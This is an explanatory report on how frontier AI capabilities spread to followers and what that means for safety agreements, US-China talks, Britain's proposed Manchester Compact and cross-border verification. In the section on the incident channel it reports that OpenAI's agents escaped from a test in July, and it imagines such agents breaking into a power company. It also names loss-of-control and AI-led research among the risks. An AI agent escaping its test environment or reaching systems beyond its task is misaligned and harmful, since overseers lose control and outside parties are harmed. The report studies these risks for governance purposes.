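A capability spreads from its first developer to others in several ways at once, the steadiest of which is falling cost. Chips get cheaper and researchers find ways to train equally good models with fewer operations, so each year more organizations can afford to repeat what only the richest could do before.

Ideas spread too, even when companies try to keep them secret. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining in detail how it had trained the model. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, a model of similar ability, with a paper describing its training. Just knowing that an approach works helps companies that are behind, because they can tell which line of research is worth funding.

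An open-weight release spreads capabilities even faster, since the recipient does not have to train anything. Users can also remove an open model's guardrails, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). They may not need a data center. A 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year.

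Even if a company keeps its weights private, a rival can copy some of its model's abilities through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek did this openly with its own models, using about 800,000 examples produced with R1 to teach smaller models to reason. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had distilled Claude without permission, using some 24,000 fraudulent accounts to run about 16 million exchanges. Distillation requires access to the model, so a company that keeps its newest model internal can prevent rivals from distilling it until release.

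Researchers also change jobs, and they take with them their knowledge of which experiments failed. California law voids most agreements that would stop an employee from joining a competitor. Finally, someone could steal or leak a model's weights, which would erase a lead at once. In 2023, the weights of Meta's LLaMA model appeared on a public forum about a week after Meta gave them to approved researchers.

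A shared plan could slow some of this if its members delayed releases, improved their security and agreed to hold back the details of dangerous methods. They could not stop chips from getting cheaper or prevent an outsider from discovering the same methods. Secrecy would also make the plan harder to check.

### How far behind the followers are

Epoch uses its capabilities index to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. It takes the score of the best open-weight model and calculates how much earlier the best closed models reached it.

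| Comparison | Lag | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight behind closed, overall | 3 months | October 2025 |
| Open-weight behind closed, overall | 4 months | May 2026 |
| Open-weight behind closed, reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months | September 2026 |
| Open-weight behind closed, cyber capabilities | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 |
| Chinese behind American, overall | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Since 2023 |

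The four-month gap equals about eight points on the index, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as slightly wider than in October 2025, so open models have not been steadily catching up. Semafor reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found a similar lag of four to seven months in cyber capabilities.

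The last row comes from a separate comparison by Epoch AI, which found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American. Open-weight models trail by four months and Chinese models by seven, even though many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Much of the difference probably comes from the periods covered, since the seven months is an average that includes 2023 and 2024. In Epoch's more recent data, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier.

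Other measures make the gap look smaller. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the gap between the top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely". Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) puts the remaining difference at 2.7%. But a small percentage can represent several months of work. On Epoch's index, Kimi K2.6 scored only 5% below the best American model of the same month, and that percentage would change if Epoch started its scale at a different number. The lag in months is more useful for planning an agreement.

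Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, renewed the debate in July. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that it beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose, and Claude Fable 5 on 12. It also ranked third on an index run by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis. The tests a developer selects usually favor its own model, but the independent ranking suggests that at least one Chinese company was close behind the leaders last summer.

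Epoch's figures could also understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?* compared public benchmarks with private ones, which developers cannot train for, and found that the public ones understated it by almost a factor of two. Private tests could overstate the gap, because testers may run open models through outside hosting companies that degrade their performance. Individual scores are also imprecise enough that the 95% confidence intervals for Kimi K2.6 and Gemini 3 Pro overlap almost entirely.

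These comparisons depend on models that outsiders can test, usually after release. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and its followers release theirs immediately, its real lead is about three months longer than the published estimate.

### What falling costs do to a lead

Suppose a leading company spends $1 billion to train a model with a certain capability, and a smaller developer has a hundredth of that budget, $10 million. If the cost of the same capability falls threefold every year, it is $333 million after one year, $111 million after two and about $12 million after four. The smaller developer can afford it after about 4.2 years. In general:

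years = ln(ratio of the budgets) / ln(yearly fall in cost)

If the cost falls tenfold a year, the wait is two years. The wait is shorter if the smaller developer's budget also grows. If the cost falls threefold a year, for example, doubling the budget every year cuts the wait from 4.2 years to about 2.6.

The real rate probably lies between these two, closer to the first. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. Chips also deliver roughly a third more computing power per dollar each year, so the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about 3.8-fold a year.

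| Yearly fall in cost | Wait with a hundredth of the budget | Wait with a tenth of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 2.1 years |
| 3.8-fold | 3.4 years | 1.7 years |
| 10-fold | 2 years | 1 year |

The uncertainty is large. Ho and colleagues' 95% confidence interval for the halving time runs from 5 to 14 months, so a developer with a hundredth of the budget could wait from a little over two years to a little over five. Their data also end before companies began to train reasoning models.

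Recent followers have caught up much faster than the formula predicts. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 less than seven months later. It scored slightly higher than Grok 4 and took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, one eighty-sixth as many.

That comparison exaggerates the fall in the computation needed. Epoch labels its figure for Grok 4 speculative, and xAI apparently got less from its computing power than OpenAI did, since GPT-5 scored higher a month later with about an eighth of the operations. Nearly six months after GPT-5, Kimi K2.5 scored 1.8 points lower than it with about an eleventh of the computation. If the computation needed fell 3.8-fold a year, an elevenfold reduction should have taken 1.8 years.

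The most likely explanation is that followers do not have to rediscover everything. Moonshot could read other companies' papers and, if Anthropic's accusation is right, learn from Claude's answers. Estimates of training compute also leave out salaries and failed experiments, and a follower may spend less on these because others have already found out what works. The 3.4-year figure therefore best describes how long a small developer would wait if it copied nothing.

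### The argument that governance cannot keep up

These trends support a serious argument against any agreement among the leaders. As more developers reach a given level, an agreement that covers all of them needs more signatures and more inspectors, and one refusal can spoil it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that controlling which systems people build and how they spread becomes less feasible as developers multiply, and that such control blocks helpful uses along with harmful ones.

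The newcomers are also harder to detect. Governments can find a company that fills a new data center with a hundred thousand chips, but they would struggle to find one that needs a few hundred and rents them in three countries.

Legal thresholds based on computing power weaken in the same way. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, which is California's threshold. If methods become three times as efficient each year, training it will take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations in two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three. To keep covering it, a government would have to lower its threshold every year and regulate more and smaller organizations. Training Kimi K2.5 took a seventeenth of California's threshold and less than the 10²⁵ operations at which the European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

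The last part of the argument is that restraint only changes who leads. Suppose the members of an agreement are seven months ahead of an outsider and slow to half speed, while the outsider continues at full speed. After 14 months, the outsider has made 14 months of progress and the members have made seven, so the members' lead is gone.

| Members' speed | Time until an outsider 4 months behind catches up | Time until an outsider 7 months behind catches up |
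|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 4 months | 7 months |
| Half speed | 8 months | 14 months |
| 80% of full speed | 20 months | 35 months |

The objection is therefore strong against a long halt by the leaders alone, but much weaker against a mild slowdown. ABC News reported in September that Amodei makes the same case for a speed limit between countries, arguing that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage.

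The outsider may also take longer to catch up than the table shows, because some of its speed comes from copying the leaders. If the leaders released nothing new for a year, it would have less to distill and fewer published results to follow. But an outsider that began automating its own research could speed up sharply just as it drew level.

### Who benefits from cheaper training

Falling costs help the largest developers too. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish an access effect, where more people can afford a given capability, from a performance effect, where everyone can get more capability for the same money.

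For example, suppose one developer has $10 billion and another has $100 million, and efficiency triples in a year. The smaller one can now train a model that would have cost $300 million, and the larger one a model that would have cost $30 billion. The smaller developer can train a more capable model than before, but it is no closer to the leader. Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that companies with the most computing power will usually discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, so it is especially important that these companies test their models and share what they learn about the risks.

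This answers part of the argument against governance. An agreement among a handful of companies can cover the places where a new danger is likely to appear first, even if it covers few of the places where the danger will exist two years later. But a model skilled enough to help someone make a biological weapon can still do so after the leading companies have moved far beyond that level. Their lead helps protect people only if they use their better models for defense.

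The case for an agreement therefore depends on the kind of risk.

| | Risks that appear first at the frontier | Risks that grow with wide access |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Losing control of the most capable model; AI taking over its own development; one company or state gaining lasting dominance | Help with biological weapons; automated hacking; fraud |
| Who has to act | A few developers and their governments | Everyone who runs a system worth attacking, as well as developers |
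| What an agreement among leaders can do | Test, slow or stop before anyone builds the dangerous system | Delay access and give defenders a warning |
| What it cannot do | Bind outsiders that reach the same level later | Recall models that people have downloaded |

Loss of control belongs in the first column only for a while. A year after the leaders learn to automate AI research, several less careful developers may be able to do it too. An agreement that worked well the first time would then need new members, or would need to have already produced safety methods easy enough for outsiders to adopt.

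Lawfare notes that government reviews before deployment do little about the risks in the frontier column, because those risks might come from models that companies use internally.

### Using the delay to prepare

For the risks that grow with access, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues that governments should plan for diffusion instead of trying to prevent it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she calls the time available to prepare an "adaptation buffer". According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*, the buffer begins when someone first demonstrates a capability, typically at high cost, and ends when the capability is widely available. Toner considers using this time well more realistic and less authoritarian than nonproliferation.

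The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* describes what nuclear nonproliferation has required, including a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Even with these measures, governments could partly enforce nonproliferation only because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make. The closest equivalent in AI is advanced chips. The need for them limits who can train a frontier model, but it does little to stop someone from running a small model already on a laptop.

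The buffer's usefulness depends on how long the defense takes. In cybersecurity, Epoch's figures imply six or seven months before an open-weight model matches a closed one. That is enough time for a software company to search its code with the best closed model and repair much of what it finds. But the repairs also have to reach users. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Anyone could read the fixes as soon as they were published, and the model used them to identify the flaws they repaired. A longer buffer would have done little to prevent this, but faster updates would have helped.

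Biological defenses take longer. The first thoroughly tested COVID-19 vaccine received emergency approval about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and that was exceptionally fast. A buffer of four to seven months would be too short to develop a new vaccine, though it could be enough to tighten screening of DNA orders.

An agreement among the leaders could lengthen the buffer before a new capability spreads. They could give defenders early access, keep the capability from everyone else for a few more months and avoid publishing the details. OpenAI already describes the present as a "defenders window", a limited period in which frontier AI can help protect critical systems before powerful attacks become widespread. Lehane expects models from around the world, including open ones, to approach today's frontier. To give defenders this time, the agreement would need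 to last only until the defensive work is done, and it would not need to include every developer.

Some writers go further and treat defense as the main task. *You Can't Export Control the Future*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, argues that as open-weight models mature, adversaries' access to computing power matters less and protecting the systems already in use matters more. It compares the likely result to fraud prevention. The comparison works for frequent, small harms, because banks can absorb daily fraud losses and learn from each case, but it is a poor guide to engineered pandemics, where the first failure could be catastrophic.

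Bernardi and colleagues recommend adaptation as a complement to controls on development, so a government would pursue both.

### Invention and adoption

Another reply to the pessimists is that having a capability is different from using it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish inventing AI methods from developing products and from adopting them, which requires people and organizations to change how they work. They expect adoption to take decades in many fields, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Factories, for instance, took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. On this view, society has much more time than the four-month gap between models suggests.

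The argument is persuasive for hospitals and power companies, which need approvals, training and insurance before they rely on a new system. It is less reassuring about attackers, who need no regulator's permission and can tolerate a tool that fails nine times out of ten. Slow adoption can make things worse if attackers start using a new model in a week and the hospitals they target need two years to buy the defensive version.

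AI developers face the fewest obstacles to adopting AI. Anthropic handed most of its coding to Claude in little more than a year, without needing anyone else's approval. Slow adoption therefore protects least against recursive self-improvement, where a developer is also the first user of the tool it invents. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction is a good reason to doubt forecasts of sudden change across the economy, but developers still need an agreement about what happens inside their laboratories.

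### The incident channel between the United States and China

To outlast the lag, an agreement would have to include Chinese developers, which in practice means involving the US and Chinese governments. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that in September, after a three-day summit in Washington, the two sides said they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue in November.

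The published commitment is very short. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where China writes "AI". Both governments promise to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to establish the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

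Even a basic channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Suppose an American company's agents escaped from a test, as OpenAI's did in July, and broke into a Chinese power company. The Chinese government might take this for a deliberate attack unless the US government called quickly to explain. But a capability jump that had harmed nobody might not count as an incident, as with the Californian and European reporting rules, and a government might not want to tell a rival about it anyway.

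Before the November talks in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The main result he described afterward was a narrower agreement between Trump and Xi that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this would work. The pledge covers military use of AI and does not limit what companies may develop.

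Trump and Xi remain far apart on AI regulation. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that it could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Gilad Abiri's opinion article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), proposes that the next US-China talks cover what developers must do before they release a system. That would bring the talks much closer to the subject of a shared safety plan.

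Amodei has ranked the possible agreements by difficulty. The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require countries to test models before release, possibly through a global standards body. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. By December, the two governments had agreed on none of these.

### Chip controls and Chinese developers

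The United States is also trying to widen its lead. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese organizations rent in data centers abroad. AsiaOne reports that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, remained the most advanced China could buy with a license. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China was trying to build its own chips. He thought China was probably many years behind.

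Amodei supports both export controls and safety talks, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The controls could allow a longer slowdown. If they extended the American lead from seven months to 14, American companies could run at half speed for 28 months, rather than 14, before a Chinese rival caught up. But the controls also give China less reason to trust an American proposal to slow down, because the proposal could look like another way to keep China behind. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators expected more restrictions and thought these would only push Chinese companies toward self-sufficiency. They also claimed that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing, and pointed to the AI partnerships that China had formed with 28 countries in July.

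Chinese developers have said less than their government about what they would do after a capability jump. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, signed safety commitments drafted by a Chinese industry association. They promised to test their models for dangers, maintain safety teams and be more open, but set no common point at which they would stop. Z.ai, which also signed the Seoul commitments, has gone furthest. None of the main Chinese developers has publicly offered to slow down if American companies do, and the American companies have not made a specific offer for them to accept.

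### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

Britain wants to bring in more countries. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said Britain would use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Burnham warned of a tipping point at which AI could improve itself without human direction. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

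- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves the public good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The G20 is a sensible place to seek an agreement. Its members include the United States, China and France, the home countries of all nine companies in the latest AI Safety Index. But it works by consensus, and its declarations are not binding. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, Krasodomski (2026) therefore argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. Trump's remarks in Shenzhen suggest that American support will be hard to get.

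The compact is still a proposal. Its third guardrail calls for an outside check, but the list does not specify what would trigger a slowdown, who would order one or what would happen to a country that refused. Some of this could come in the details of new international standards, which Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, which could help governments that have no testers of their own.

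Britain is giving international talks on AI regulation priority over a dedicated AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Common rules would be more useful than British ones because most frontier developers are based elsewhere. But if the talks fail, Britain will have gone a year without common rules or a dedicated AI law of its own.

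### What one country can check about another

None of these diplomatic efforts has produced an inspection system. Countries can still learn a good deal without one, but they learn least about the most important aspects of a capability jump.

| What a country might promise | How another could check | What the check could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Its developers' released models have working safeguards | Test the models | Stronger models that the developers have not released |
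| It is not building more large data centers | Satellite images, power use and construction records | Many small sites, and what the chips are doing |
| Its companies are not renting restricted chips abroad | Customer records from cloud companies | Rentals through front companies |
| It is not running training above a limit | Inspectors at declared sites, with access to logs | Undeclared sites |
| It is limiting AI's role in AI research | Embedded evaluators inside each developer | Almost everything, if the evaluators lack full access |

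Checks on released models are the easiest, and they are already happening. CAISI, the American AI testing office, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in 2025 without needing China's permission. Open-weight models are harder to control than closed ones, but they are the simplest to test because anyone can download them and look for hidden abilities or weak safeguards.

Large data centers are also hard to hide, since they need land, cooling and as much electricity as a city. But satellite images don't show whether the chips inside are training a model or answering customers' questions. For others to check, a country would have to accept inspectors or monitoring equipment of the kind in the draft treaty. It would also have to declare smaller and smaller sites as training becomes more efficient.

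AI-led research is the hardest to check from outside because it can happen on computers a company already owns, using a model nobody else has seen. The United States and China could agree to test released models even if they trusted each other very little. But to enforce a limit on recursive self-improvement, each would have to let the other's inspectors, or a third party both trusted, watch its most valuable research.
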